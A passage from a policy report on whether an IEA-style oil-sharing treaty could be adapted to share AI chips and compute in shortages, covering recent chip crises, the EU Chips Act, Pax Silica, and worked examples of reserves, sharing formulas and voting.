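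Chips cannot be stored cheaply, which is a serious disadvantage. IEA members could turn from sharing to stock releases because they had oil in storage. Chip users have no similar stockpile, and keeping one would take chips out of use during a shortage. They would have to rely more on lending and restraint, which oil importers found harder than releasing stocks. Long contracts also make sharing harder, because sending new chips to a country in need could mean breaking a contract with another customer.

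Compute is distributed so unequally that the United States could easily replace its partners' losses, but they would struggle to replace its own. Suppose the United States has 75 units of compute and its partners have 25. If the partners lose a fifth of theirs, the United States can replace it by lending 5 units, less than 7 per cent of its own. If the United States loses a fifth, its partners would have to lend 15 of their 25 units. Oil sharing promised the United States substantial help in an embargo, but its partners in a compute agreement could never offer it much protection with their own chips. They would need to offer something else, such as memory, chipmaking equipment or electricity for new data centres.

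## What have governments done and agreed in chip shortages so far?

Since 2020 governments have faced a worldwide shortage of ordinary chips, a dispute that held up one company's products, and the present shortage of AI chips. They have mostly responded by subsidising factories and controlling exports. The European Union (EU) also has a law for directing chips to essential users in a crisis, but has had little chance to test it.

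### The shortage of 2020–22

In early 2020 the Covid-19 pandemic closed factories and delayed shipping. Carmakers expected sales to fall and cancelled their chip orders. When people began buying cars again, chipmakers had already given the capacity to other customers. CNAS cites an estimate that the shortage cost the car industry $210 billion in 2021. Germany made 34 per cent fewer cars that year than in 2019, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) on its chip policy. The shortage also affected medical equipment, renewable energy and defence.

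Governments then began to subsidise chip factories on a large scale. The United States, China, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan launched support packages, and the Commission proposed the European Chips Act in February 2022. Before then, EU governments could rarely subsidise a chip factory outside the Union's poorer regions, and they gave about €2.1 billion in such aid between 2013 and early 2022. Under the Act, the Commission has approved aid for eleven projects that will cost more than €32 billion in public and private money.

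Subsidies do less harm to other countries than hoarding does, because a new factory eventually adds chips that anyone can buy, while a hoarder takes oil off the market. But a new factory opens too late to help in the shortage that prompted the subsidy. Governments also compete for the same few companies, and some of the money may only change where a factory is built. Germany offered Intel €10 billion to build one of the world's most advanced plants in Magdeburg. Intel, which was losing money and had no committed customers for the plant, cancelled the project in July 2025.

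The Commission expects the EU's chipmaking capacity to grow by more than 38 per cent by 2030. Other regions are growing about as fast, so the EU's share of world capacity will stay at about 8 per cent. A study for the Commission found that without the Act, Europe's share of the industry's revenue would have fallen from 8.5 to 5.9 per cent. The subsidies have probably kept Europe from falling further behind, but they have not made it much less dependent on foreign chips.

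Some governments have also been promised future supply in return for their money. ESMC, a joint venture led by TSMC, is building a factory in Saxony, Germany, and has pledged to put EU and German orders first in a supply crisis. The factory will make chips for cars and industry rather than advanced AI chips. If many governments get such promises, customers in countries without factories will wait longest in a shortage.

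### The Nexperia dispute

Nexperia, a Dutch company, makes chips for cars and consumer electronics. The Chinese group Wingtech has owned most of it since 2019, according to The Decoder. In autumn 2025 three governments intervened in its business within a week.

| Date (2025) | Action |
|---|---|
| 29 September | The United States extends its export restrictions to companies at least half-owned by firms on its trade blacklist, which includes Wingtech |
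| 30 September | The Dutch government uses an emergency law, the Goods Availability Act, to intervene in Nexperia |
| 4 October | China bans Nexperia's Chinese arm and its subcontractors from exporting certain products made in China |
| 12 October | The Dutch government makes its order public |

The Dutch government wanted to ensure that Nexperia's products would remain available in an emergency, and feared that Europe would lose the company's technical knowledge. The American rule gave Nexperia 60 days to adjust (Evertiq, 2025), so the Chinese ban was the more immediate threat to supply. Nexperia said the ban covered finished components and partly assembled products, and asked the Chinese authorities for an exemption.

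The timing suggests that China was retaliating, but it doesn't show whether China was responding to the American rule, the Dutch order or both. Although the Dutch government could give orders to the head office, it could not get the products out of China. A country that controls one stage of chip production may still depend on a government that controls another.

The EU responded mainly with diplomacy. On 31 October its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said she was working towards a "diplomatic breakthrough" (Foo and Landauro, 2025, *EU seeks diplomatic solution with Nexperia*). The Commission set up a task force of experts from eight member countries to collect evidence, because coordinating all 27 would have taken too long. It did not activate the emergency powers in the Chips Act.

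In December the Dutch government sent the other EU governments a note about the dispute, *Nexperia update and next steps* (Council of the European Union, 2025). The note called for more secure supplies across Europe's strategic industries but did not propose that countries share chips in the next disruption.

### Export rules in the AI chip shortage

The United States controls exports of American AI chips and restricts what foreign companies that use American technology may sell to China. According to *Pax Silica*, an analysis by Spain's Elcano Royal Institute, the Dutch company ASML had to stop selling advanced chipmaking machines to China. South Korean memory makers limited their sales there after direct American pressure.

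Governments have therefore already persuaded companies to give up valuable sales for a common policy, but that policy aimed to keep chips and equipment away from a rival. Governments would find it harder to agree which friendly country should get fewer chips than it needs, because companies in each country would want them.

The United States has also loosened its limits on AI chip sales to China. Until December 2025, the only AI chip Nvidia could legally sell there was the H20, a deliberately limited model. That month the US government allowed sales of the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Elcano Royal Institute saw this as a concession to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, since Nvidia wanted more foreign revenue while its largest American customers were designing their own chips.

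The new rule requires exporters to certify that their sales to China will not divert manufacturing capacity from the American market. CNAS doubts that any company could credibly certify this, because the H200 competes with newer chips for the same scarce capacity.

Even if exporters can meet the condition, it protects only American buyers. Suppose Nvidia can make 100 units of chips and has promised 70 to American customers and 30 to customers in allied countries. If it sells 10 units to China and cuts allied deliveries to 20, American customers still get all 70. To protect allies, the condition would have to cover their orders too.

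Allied countries cannot be sure of getting American chips. Members of the European Parliament have asked the Commission about American limits on AI chip exports to EU countries. According to *The European Chips Act* (Lotito, 2026), the Commission promised to defend the EU's single market against trade restrictions and suggested better coordination of Europe's own export controls. Neither step would give a European company a claim on American chips.

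CNAS argues that the United States would harm itself by withholding chips from its allies. Most exported chips go to data centres that American companies build abroad, and without those sites they might again run short of buildings with enough electricity. This is a good reason to keep exporting to allies that host American data centres, but a weaker one to supply a European or Japanese AI company that wants its own chips.

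Congress is also considering the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify where exported AI chips are and make companies report suspected diversions. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. The bill is meant to stop smuggling, but the same information could help governments see how many chips each country has.

The US government has done little to ration compute at home. Congress approved $30 million to continue, through fiscal year 2026, a programme that gives researchers access to computing power, but the programme does not require any company to use less compute. CNAS calculates that the private sector is investing about $23,000 in AI for every dollar of the programme's funding.

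### What can the EU do in a chip crisis?

The European Union adopted its Chips Act in September 2023. The Act allows the Commission to intervene in the chip market during a "crisis stage". A crisis has to meet two conditions:

- Serious disruptions in the supply chain, or serious obstacles to trade, are causing significant shortages.
- The shortages prevent the supply, repair or maintenance of essential products and would seriously harm critical sectors.

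The Act lists 13 critical sectors, including energy, health, transport, defence and digital infrastructure. It does not set a percentage like the IEA's 7 per cent trigger, so officials have to judge whether a shortage is serious enough to count as a crisis. This avoids some of the problems the IEA had with inaccurate figures near a fixed threshold, but it gives governments more room to disagree.

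A national authority that learns of a serious risk must alert the Commission. The Commission then calls a meeting of the European Semiconductor Board, on which every member country has a seat. If the Commission finds good evidence of a crisis, it may ask the Council of member governments to activate the crisis stage for up to 12 months. The Council decides by qualified majority, so no single country can block activation.

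The EU crisis stage starts only if the Commission proposes it and enough governments vote in favour, whereas the IEA's oil sharing starts unless enough governments vote against it. The Act also sets no deadline for the Commission's assessment or the Council's vote, while the oil treaty sets a deadline for each step.

Once the crisis stage begins, the Commission can use three powers. First, it can ask companies about their production capacity and current problems. It can fine a company that gives misleading answers or misses the deadline without a good reason.

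The Commission can also issue a priority-rated order, which requires a chipmaker to serve a particular customer first. These orders can go to factories with a special status under the Act and to companies that accepted the condition in return for public money. The customer must belong to a critical sector or supply one, and must already have tried to protect itself against the shortage. The customer pays a "fair and reasonable price", and the chipmaker is not liable for breaking other contracts if filling the order requires it.

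A chip-sharing agreement would also face the problem these rules solve, because manufacturers have sold much of their production years ahead. But the Commission may use such orders only as a last resort. It cannot issue one if the factory lacks the capacity or technical ability to fill it, or if the order would put an unreasonable burden on the company.

Finally, the Commission can buy chips on behalf of member countries if at least two ask it to, and countries can choose whether to take part. The Commission may also help pay for production in return for a priority right to the output. Joint buying could stop members from bidding against each other, but it would not stop the EU as a whole from outbidding other countries.

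The Act also prepares for foreign governments to use similar powers. If another country asks an EU company for information about its chip business, the company must tell the Commission, which can ask for similar information. If another country makes an EU company fill a priority order and this significantly harms critical sectors, the Commission may require the company to prioritise European orders too, so two governments could have competing claims on the same factory.

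Before a crisis begins, the Commission must consult relevant non-EU countries about cooperative solutions, but the Act gives those countries no claim on European chips. During a crisis, the Semiconductor Board may advise on protective measures under the EU's export rules, so the EU could consider limiting exports.

### Is the system ready?

The Commission had not activated the crisis stage by the time of its evaluation, published in June 2026. Several disruptions since 2023 did not meet the legal test, some because they affected sectors outside the list. The list includes transport but does not mention car manufacturing, which lost so much production in 2021.

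Some of the powers would not have been much use anyway. The European Court of Auditors (2025), which examines how EU policies work, found that the crisis measures were not ready for deployment. A year later, the Commission's own evaluation gave a more detailed account:

| Power | State of preparation in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Compulsory information requests | Ready |
| Priority-rated orders | Not ready. The factories will not operate until 2028, and the Commission has not adopted the detailed rules |
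| Joint purchasing | Legally ready, but the Commission is still preparing its procedures |

In November 2025 all 27 EU member countries took part in an exercise in Brussels. The organisers invented a disruption at the world's main chipmaking centres, gave each country information about its own likely losses, and asked participants how they would respond. As in the IEA's early tests, poor information was a problem. The Commission concluded that officials needed the power to collect precise data before a crisis as well as during one. Its existing monitoring system relies mainly on customs data and provides little information about distributors or the companies that use the chips.

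Even with every measure ready, the EU could do little about a shortage of AI chips. It depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for the most advanced chips, so the Commission has no European factory it could order to make them. The Commission could try to buy them jointly, but suppliers might have none to sell.

An AI chip shortage might not meet the legal test either. Digital infrastructure is a critical sector, so a shortage that stopped data centres from replacing broken equipment could qualify. But installed chips keep working when deliveries fall. If a shortage only prevented European companies from expanding, it would be hard to argue that the shortage had stopped the supply or repair of an essential product.

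### The proposed revision

In June 2026 the European Commission proposed a law to replace the Chips Act. *Chips Act 2.0* (2026) would leave the crisis stage largely unchanged, including the two conditions and the Council vote. Its main changes would apply before a crisis.

The Commission could require companies to provide information after an alert and a meeting of the Semiconductor Board, without waiting for a declared crisis. It could fine companies that gave misleading answers. Companies could avoid individual requests by joining a new data platform, which would combine their information, test the supply chain for weaknesses and warn members about likely disruptions. Only EU companies could join, so the platform might reveal little about TSMC or Nvidia's other suppliers. The Commission could still send individual requests to foreign companies that sell in the EU.

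The proposal would also allow the Commission to identify sectors at particular risk and recommend that they find second suppliers or take other precautions. If companies did too little, the Commission could make the precautions compulsory and require them to hold stocks of particular chips. Unlike the IEA's 90-day rule, the proposal sets no minimum number of days of supply. Stockpiling could suit ordinary chips for cars or medical equipment much better than AI chips, which quickly lose value in storage.

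The revision would neither require anyone to cut consumption nor give each member country a share of the available chips. The Commission plans to publish a separate guide to crisis management by the second quarter of 2027 that will set out who should do what.

These changes are not yet law. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Chips act 2.0* (2026) listed the proposal as legislation in progress on 28 October. The European Committee of the Regions' *Chips Act 2.0* reports that on 2 December an advisory body of local and regional governments adopted an opinion calling for simpler procedures and less paperwork.

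### Does Pax Silica promise anything in a shortage?

The United States has organised a wider group of chip countries called Pax Silica. Its founding declaration is dated 11 December 2025, the month Washington allowed H200 sales to China. The Elcano Royal Institute lists the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the Netherlands, Israel, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and Australia as members. Taiwan, the EU, Canada and the OECD have guest status.

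The members include most of the countries a chip-sharing agreement would need, but not Taiwan, where TSMC is based. The EU is only a guest, although the Netherlands is a member. The Elcano Royal Institute thinks the United States prefers to deal with European countries separately because this gives it more influence.

The declaration is non-binding and creates no new policy instruments, according to the institute, so it gives no member a legal claim on another's chips. The institute nevertheless expects the United States to give allies priority over other customers in a disruption, though members could not enforce this. The H200 decision is a reason for caution, because the United States allowed a rival to buy chips while its own companies and allies wanted more.

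Pax Silica could still become useful. CNAS wants Pax Silica's members to coordinate their investments so that they do not all subsidise the same stage of production and neglect others. The Elcano Royal Institute suggests that the group might eventually set up shared reserves or supply insurance. Reserves of raw materials would be easier to keep than stocks of AI chips, but they would not help a country with an immediate shortage of finished chips.

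### How close are these arrangements to the 1974 treaty?

Pax Silica has no equivalent of the main duties in the I.E.P. Agreement. The EU law comes closer, but it works mainly by giving the Commission power over companies. Member governments have to warn of shortages, share information and coordinate their national measures. They do not have to give up chips for one another, whereas IEA members promised to do so with oil.

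| | 1974 oil treaty | EU Chips Act | Proposed revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 60, later 90, days of net imports | No requirement | Commission could require stocks in sectors at risk |
| Restraint | Members cut consumption by 7 or 10 per cent | No requirement | No requirement |
| Allocation | A formula sets each country's share | Priority orders for critical sectors, but no national shares | Largely unchanged |
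| Trigger | Loss of at least 7 per cent | Serious harm to critical sectors, with no fixed percentage | Unchanged |
| Data | Regular reports, with more detail in an emergency | Voluntary before a crisis, compulsory during one | Compulsory requests possible after an alert |
| Binding votes | A special majority can stop the measures | A qualified majority must start them | Unchanged |

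## What would a sharing and restraint agreement for compute contain?

No published proposal appears to apply the IEA's whole system of stocks, restraint and sharing to AI chips. Researchers, companies and governments have suggested parts of such a system, usually for other purposes. The 1974 treaty is still a useful checklist because anyone drafting a compute agreement would face the same questions as its negotiators, although the best answers for chips are often different.

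### How far do existing proposals go?

The idea closest to oil sharing predates the present shortage. Free Malaysia Today's *US-led Indo-Pacific nations to consider emergency chip stockpile* (2022) reported that the 14 countries of the US-led Indo-Pacific Economic Framework would consider giving each other access to emergency stockpiles, including chips and medical products, during wars and pandemics. This was a plan for talks, not an agreement, and it concerned chips in general rather than AI chips specifically. The IEA has argued for stockpiles of critical minerals, citing its members' pooled oil stocks as a success, but minerals are many steps away from a finished AI chip.

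Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to form a coalition for compute, a loose network with no formal structure. Members would speed up approval of each other's data-centre investments and might get chips on better terms than non-members. They warn that a country relying on foreign data centres could lose access to them, but their remedy is to build more data centres in friendly countries. They propose no reserve, restraint or duty to share.

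*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes two plans that would give members more control over chips. The first, the Secure Chips Agreement, borrows from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members would sell advanced AI chips in large quantities only to countries that met agreed safety rules. The second is an allied partnership in which the United States, its allies and AI companies would buy chips jointly, build a very large computing cluster and train frontier models on it.

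Allies would get access to those models, so they might need fewer chips for training. But a country whose chip deliveries stopped would have no claim on its partners' chips. Belfield compares the partnership with the F-35 fighter programme, which ranks countries in tiers by how much they pay and how early they get access. The oil formula instead gives the most help to members with the largest losses.

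Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose the strictest limits on using compute in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a ban on large training runs, possibly lasting decades, to prevent anyone from building AI smarter than humans at every task before it is safe. Members would register their chips and open all but the smallest clusters to inspection. The limits would apply whether or not chips were scarce, and the articles on training and chips give no member a claim on another's supply. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments are not yet willing to sign such an agreement. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes international compute proposals as still conceptual or in early negotiation.

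### What could serve as a reserve?

A compute agreement could require members to hold stored chips, reserved cloud capacity or options to buy chips later.

Storing chips is the closest equivalent to storing oil. In early 2025, South Korea was considering a reserve of 10,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common kind of AI chip), according to Lim's *South Korea wants to stockpile 10,000 GPUs* (2025). A group that normally receives a million chips a quarter would need a hundred times as many for a 90-day reserve. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 of Nvidia's H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so a million would cost about $31 billion. Storing them would also mean giving up almost $6 billion in potential rental income every 90 days, at October 2026 prices.

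Filling the reserve during a shortage would make the shortage worse. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) considers a different kind of reserve, which would buy chips and release them slowly to slow AI progress. That reserve would probably raise the cost of compute by adding to demand. Members would do better to build their stocks after a boom, when manufacturers have chips to spare, and to raise the required level gradually, as the IEA did with oil between 1976 and 1980.

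A government could instead reserve capacity in working data centres. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called for "strategic compute" in a letter to congressional leaders and compared it with the Strategic Petroleum Reserve. Under this proposal, the US government would control a ready supply of chips, data centres, energy and operators so that it could use new AI models without delay. OpenAI would benefit because it supplies models to the government. The letter proposes no duty to share this capacity with other countries, but an international agreement could add one.

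Leaving such capacity idle would be expensive. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that an hour on a GB200, a recent Nvidia chip, sells for about $10. At that price, leaving 200,000 chips idle for 90 days would forgo $4.3 billion of income. Members could avoid most of this cost by renting the chips to customers who agree to stop using them when a government needs them. If those customers paid 10 per cent less than usual, the reserve would cost about $430 million. The US military has a similar arrangement with airlines, which commit some of their aircraft for emergencies and fly them commercially the rest of the time.

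An option would give a member the right to buy chips from future production if a shortage began. Belfield suggests that the allied partnership do something similar by ordering the next generation of chips in advance, because other customers would already have ordered the current one. Under a sharing agreement, members could pass their options to whichever country had lost the most.

Only stored chips add to supply during a shortage. A government that calls on reserved cloud capacity forces another customer to stop work, and using an option to buy chips makes another buyer wait. Options could add supply only if the payments persuaded a manufacturer to build spare capacity years beforehand. Interruptible cloud capacity looks the most practical choice because the chips stay in use, but it amounts to restraint that customers accept in advance.

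### What would members cut?

Unused computing time cannot be stored as oil can, so one member's restraint helps the others only if they receive the computing time or chips that it frees.

Governments would struggle to agree on a list of low-priority uses for companies to cut. An official may see a film studio's special effects as unimportant even when the studio faces a deadline. A simpler rule would require each large cloud company to free 10 per cent of its computing time and let it choose what to stop. The oil treaty similarly lets each government choose how to reduce consumption.

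Slower purchases would free new chips instead of computing time. If the largest buyers took 10 per cent fewer chips, suppliers could ship those chips elsewhere, and officials could check the reduction from a few companies' delivery records. Suppliers and buyers would need contracts that allowed such changes. The limit should also cover orders for later delivery, or buyers could make up the difference by taking more of next year's production.

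A cap on frontier training runs would free many chips in one place, which would suit a borrower with a large task. Scher and colleagues measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs. They would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP and require inspectors' approval for those above 10^22, an amount that 16 H100s could complete in about a week. A cap meant only to save chips in a shortage could be much higher. If 100,000 H100s ran at full speed for 90 days, they would perform:

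100,000 × 990 trillion FLOP a second × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 7.7 × 10^26 FLOP

That is about 770 times the threshold of the proposed ban, so members could set a temporary cap that affected only the largest runs. Postponing one run of this size would free 100,000 chips for a quarter. However, the burden would fall on the few countries with frontier developers, while a percentage cut would apply to every member. A developer might also get around the cap by training a smaller model and then continuing to improve it. Scher and colleagues would limit this with a separate cap of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models.

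### How would the sharing formula work?

Suppose countries A, B and C normally receive 700,000, 200,000 and 100,000 AI chips a quarter. An accident at a supplier cuts total deliveries to 700,000. Companies in A have the strongest contracts, so A loses only 11 per cent of its chips, while B loses 75 per cent and C loses 70 per cent. The agreement requires each country to cut its use of new chips by 10 per cent, and members hold stored chips in proportion to their normal deliveries. The oil formula then gives these results:

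| Thousand chips a quarter | A | B | C | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal deliveries | 700 | 200 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Deliveries in the shortage | 620 | 50 | 30 | 700 |
| Permitted use after 10 per cent restraint | 630 | 180 | 90 | 900 |
| Drawn from reserves | 140 | 40 | 20 | 200 |
| Supply right | 490 | 140 | 70 | 700 |
| Receives (+) or hands over (−) | −130 | +90 | +40 | 0 |
| New chips available to use | 630 | 180 | 90 | 900 |

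A hands over 130,000 chips, and all three countries end up 10 per cent below normal. A can still use slightly more chips than suppliers delivered to it, because it draws 140,000 from its reserve.

A would owe the same 130,000 chips if nobody had any reserves. When reserves are proportional to normal deliveries, the formula gives every member the same share of its normal supply, in this case 70 per cent. The restraint percentage does not affect the transfer either. But with an empty reserve, A would have only 490,000 new chips, 30 per cent fewer than normal, even though the accident itself cut its supply by just 11 per cent. An agreement without real stocks would therefore be much harder on its largest member.

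The oil treaty bases reserves on net imports, which would help A if it made some of its own chips. Suppose half of A's normal deliveries came from domestic factories, while B and C imported all of theirs. A's drawdown would fall from 140,000 chips to about 108,000, and its obligation from 130,000 to about 98,000. But it is hard to say where a chip comes from. If an American factory makes the logic and a South Korean factory makes the memory, members would have to agree on whether the United States has imported a chip, part of a chip or nothing.

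### What if A lends computing time instead?

Country A could keep all 620,000 of its new chips and lend the others computing time. Members could then count the chips they already have in the calculation. Suppose each country starts with ten quarters' worth of normal deliveries installed, 10 million chips in total, and shares the shortfall equally without using any reserves.

| Million installed chips after one quarter | A | B | C | Group |
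|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | 7.70 | 2.20 | 1.10 | 11.00 |
| Actual | 7.62 | 2.05 | 1.03 | 10.70 |
| Shortfall without lending (%) | 1.0 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| Borrows (+) or lends (−) | −0.13 | +0.09 | +0.04 | 0 |
| Available after lending | 7.49 | 2.14 | 1.07 | 10.70 |
| Shortfall after lending (%) | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

A again has to provide 130,000 chips, but this is now less than 2 per cent of its chips. It lends them for 90 days and then gets them back. The loan comes to about 281 million chip-hours, worth $2.8 billion at $10 an hour.

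B and C receive much less than they would if A gave them the chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that data centres replace their chips every four years, so a 90-day loan supplies about a sixteenth of the computing that a new chip would provide over those four years. B and C would still be short when the loan ended, even if deliveries had returned to normal, because the missing chips would never have arrived. If the shortage continued at the same rate, A would have to lend 260,000 chips by the end of the second quarter and 520,000 by the end of the fourth.

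Members would therefore have to decide when loans end. According to the 2022 text of the oil treaty on Likumi.lv, emergency measures stop once the Secretariat finds that the loss has fallen below the trigger, unless a special majority votes to continue them. If a chip agreement copied this rule, loans would end as soon as deliveries recovered, and B and C would still be behind. It would be fairer to them to continue the loans until they had caught up, perhaps with first claim on any extra production, though A would reasonably want a time limit.

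### How would members measure a shortage?

Members would need a common unit for different kinds of chips. The oil treaty converts fuels such as petrol and diesel into an equivalent amount of crude. Scher and colleagues use the H100-equivalent, which is 990 trillion operations a second at a standard level of precision. If a newer chip counted as 2.5 of these, A could provide 130,000 H100-equivalents with 52,000 of the newer chips.

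This unit leaves out memory and the connections between chips. Scher and colleagues think those matter less than speed when the aim is to limit training, but a borrower needs chips that can run its programs. If a sharing agreement counted only operations, A could meet its obligation with old or poorly connected chips that B could hardly use. The agreement would therefore also need minimum standards for memory, networking and software.

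The oil treaty's base period would work badly for chips. For an emergency in January, it would be roughly the year to the previous September. The treaty's drafters asked a committee to study whether this period should allow for growth, but oil use grew slowly compared with compute. If deliveries of compute were tripling every year, the average for those four quarters would be 40 per cent of what members expected for the quarter beginning in January. Deliveries would have to fall about 63 per cent short of expectations before they were 7 per cent below the base.

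Members could instead use the deliveries that suppliers had promised for the coming quarter, but buyers would then have a reason to order too much. It would be safer to take each country's recent deliveries and raise them all by the same growth rate, so that no country could increase its share by placing extra orders. But a country just starting to build data centres would then have almost no supply right, so members might want to guarantee newcomers a minimum amount.

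How soon the agreement is triggered depends heavily on whether members count new deliveries or installed chips. In the example, deliveries fall by 30 per cent immediately, far more than the IEA's 7 per cent trigger. The shortfall in installed chips, measured against plan, is only 2.7 per cent after one quarter, 5 per cent after two and 6.9 per cent after three, and it passes 7 per cent only in the fourth. A trigger based on deliveries would give members time to arrange loans before the shortage did much damage, while one based on installed chips would prevent them from acting on a brief interruption.

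Members would also have to decide which causes of a shortage can trigger sharing. An agreement that covered only lost supplies would not apply to the AI chip shortage of 2026, which comes from rising demand. But if unmet orders counted as a shortage, companies could trigger sharing by ordering more chips. It would probably be better to cover only supply losses from events such as accidents, wars and export bans. The agreement should state that a ban by another member counts, because otherwise the country that caused a shortage could argue that it owed nothing.

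### Who would have to report?

Belfield thinks a chip registry could begin with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet. The IEA relied on about forty companies for its oil figures. The six could account for many of the most advanced chips, but they do not include the memory makers, whose output also limits deliveries, or specialist cloud companies such as CoreWeave. Chipmakers would need to report orders and expected deliveries by country, and cloud companies would need to report how many chips they had and how much computing time they could free up. Confidentiality would be harder to protect than in the oil system, because where one company buys most of a country's chips, even a national total reveals that company's plans.

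Each member would have to report its normal and actual deliveries, installed chips, reserves and available computing time, and could gain chips by reporting false figures. If B hid 20,000 of the 50,000 chips it received in the example, the formula would give it 106,000 from A instead of 90,000, which is 16,000 more than its fair share. Officials could catch some false reports by comparing them with suppliers' records. Scher and colleagues propose a register of each large cluster's location, chip types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers, which members would update at least every 90 days. Loans would be harder to check, because a lender could falsely claim that its chips were busy or provide slower ones than it had promised. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that on-chip meters and cryptographic proofs of how companies use their chips are not yet good enough for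 such checks. Scher and colleagues expect that developing reliable monitoring features will take another two to five years, so members would at first depend on company records and inspectors.

### Who pays, and who must deliver?

The IEA's dispute over whether to use contract or spot prices could arise again with chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found a lowest advertised price of $10.50 per hour for a GB200 in May 2026, but large customers with multi-year contracts usually pay less. For the 281 million chip-hours in the example, each additional dollar in the hourly price would cost the borrowers another $281 million.

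Members could fix the price of shared computing time in advance, based on deals made before the shortage. This would protect borrowers from a sudden rise, but cloud companies would want to sell their time elsewhere for more. If buyers and sellers negotiated the price during the shortage, companies would be more willing to lend, but a poorer member might be unable to afford its share. As a compromise, borrowers could pay the fixed price, and governments could use a common fund to pay companies the difference between that and the market price. This would make the cost of sharing visible, and members would have to agree beforehand how to divide it.

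Someone would also have to compensate the customers who lost their chips or computing time. Every member would need a law like the EU's Chips Act to protect companies that break other contracts in order to share. Belfield notes that in the United States, the Defense Production Act lets the government require companies to fill its orders first. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that using this power over scarce electrical equipment could backfire because AI technology changes so fast. The same risk applies to chips, so it would be wise to ask for voluntary offers first and use compulsory orders only as a last resort, as the IEA did.

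### Who could start or stop sharing?

Suppose sixteen countries used the oil treaty's voting rule but divided the 100 consumption votes according to compute. If the United States had 75 per cent of the group's compute, it would have 78 of the 148 votes, compared with 51 in the original treaty. The other fifteen would together have 47 per cent of the votes, less than the 60 per cent required for a majority. They could no longer pass any decision that the United States opposed, including a decision to start sharing if the secretariat had failed to act.

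Under the original rules for a group-wide shortage, the United States would still need the votes of at least eleven other countries to stop sharing once the secretariat had declared an emergency. The automatic start would therefore protect smaller members even more than it did in the oil system. Members could also limit any one country's votes or give extra votes to countries that supply memory and chipmaking machines. The United States might refuse to join on those terms, since it would probably have to provide most of the computing time.

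The existing proposals give the largest powers more control. Belfield considers consensus, equal votes and votes based partly on funding, but expects the United States to make the main decisions in the allied partnership after consulting the others. Scher and colleagues would begin with an executive council of the United States and China, each with a veto. Either arrangement might suit a joint project or a limit on training, but in a sharing agreement it would let the country with the most chips decide, after a shortage had begun, whether it had to share any.

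Members would also need a way to update the rules. Any new obligation under the oil treaty requires a unanimous vote, which would be slow for technology that changes every year. Scher and colleagues would let the head of a technical body change some limits immediately in an urgent case, but the change would lapse after thirty days without the council's approval. A chip agreement could use this procedure for technical details such as the value of a new chip in H100-equivalents. Governments would probably insist on voting on changes to the restraint percentage or the sharing formula, because those would alter how much each country had to give up.

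## Would chip-consuming states keep such commitments?

Even a well-drafted compute agreement would fail if governments ignored it once chips ran short. No country has faced that choice yet, so the best available evidence comes from simple models, research on AI races, and what governments have said and done about related questions.

### When does sharing pay?

IEA members accepted a duty to give up oil in one crisis partly because they might need it in the next. Sharing chips is more complicated because a government may expect AI to bring military and economic power, and so care about how much its partner gains as well as how much it loses itself. Political scientists call this a concern for relative gains.

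A small model illustrates the effect. Suppose that a country loses 1 by giving up a chip, and that a country in shortage gains v by receiving it, because it would otherwise have to stop more important work. Each country subtracts λ times the other's gain from its own. A country with λ = 0 ignores its partner's gains, and one with λ = 1 counts them as equal losses to itself.

The giver therefore loses 1 + λv today. If the partner returns the favour in a later shortage, the original giver gains v, plus λ because the partner now bears a cost of 1. Let p be the chance of getting that help, and δ the weight a government puts on a later benefit compared with one today. Sharing pays if:

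δp(v + λ) ≥ 1 + λv

The table uses v = 3 and δ = 0.9. These numbers are invented, so only the pattern matters.

| λ | Loss from giving now | Gain from help later, before discounting | Chance of help needed (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.37 |
| 0.25 | 1.75 | 3.25 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | Sharing never pays |

When λ is above about 0.8, even certain help later is not enough to make keeping the commitment worthwhile. Greater need doesn't solve the problem, because the partner's gain grows with it. If a chip is worth 10 to the country in shortage (v = 10), the probability of later help, p, must still exceed 0.63 at λ = 0.5. At λ = 1, no value of v is high enough.

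A country that receives chips can pay for them instead of returning the help later. With v = 3 and λ = 0, any price between 1 and 3 leaves both countries better off. At λ = 0.5, the range narrows to between 1.67 and 2.33. At λ = 1, the only possible price is 2, where both gain equally and so neither has a reason to trade. Friendly countries can therefore trade even if one of them will never have chips to send back, but close rivals can agree on almost no price.

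### The United States and its allies

Who would give and who would receive depends on the membership:

| Members | Usual giver | Usual receivers | What the giver could get |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States and its allies | The United States | Allies with little compute | Memory, chipmaking machines, electricity, data-centre sites and loyal customers |
| Consumer states without the United States | Members whose supplies are intact | Members that have lost theirs | Similar help later, and more bargaining power with suppliers |
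| A group with both the United States and China | The United States | China and smaller members | Perhaps refined minerals, or limits on Chinese AI |

Allies have so much less compute than the United States that they could seldom repay it in kind. If the United States were the country in need in one shortage out of five, and its allies could then return only half of what it had given, p in the model would effectively be about 0.1, well below the 0.37 needed even at λ = 0.

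Its allies would have to reciprocate in other ways, and they have plenty to offer. The Elcano Royal Institute counts more than 50 points in the chip supply chain where one region controls over 65 per cent of the world market. Several of the most important are in the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan.

But Washington already gets much of this, including limits on sales to China, without promising chips to anyone. Even the priority that the institute expects allies to get in a disruption would remain largely at American discretion. The US government therefore has little reason to accept a formula that would limit its freedom to decide case by case whom to help.

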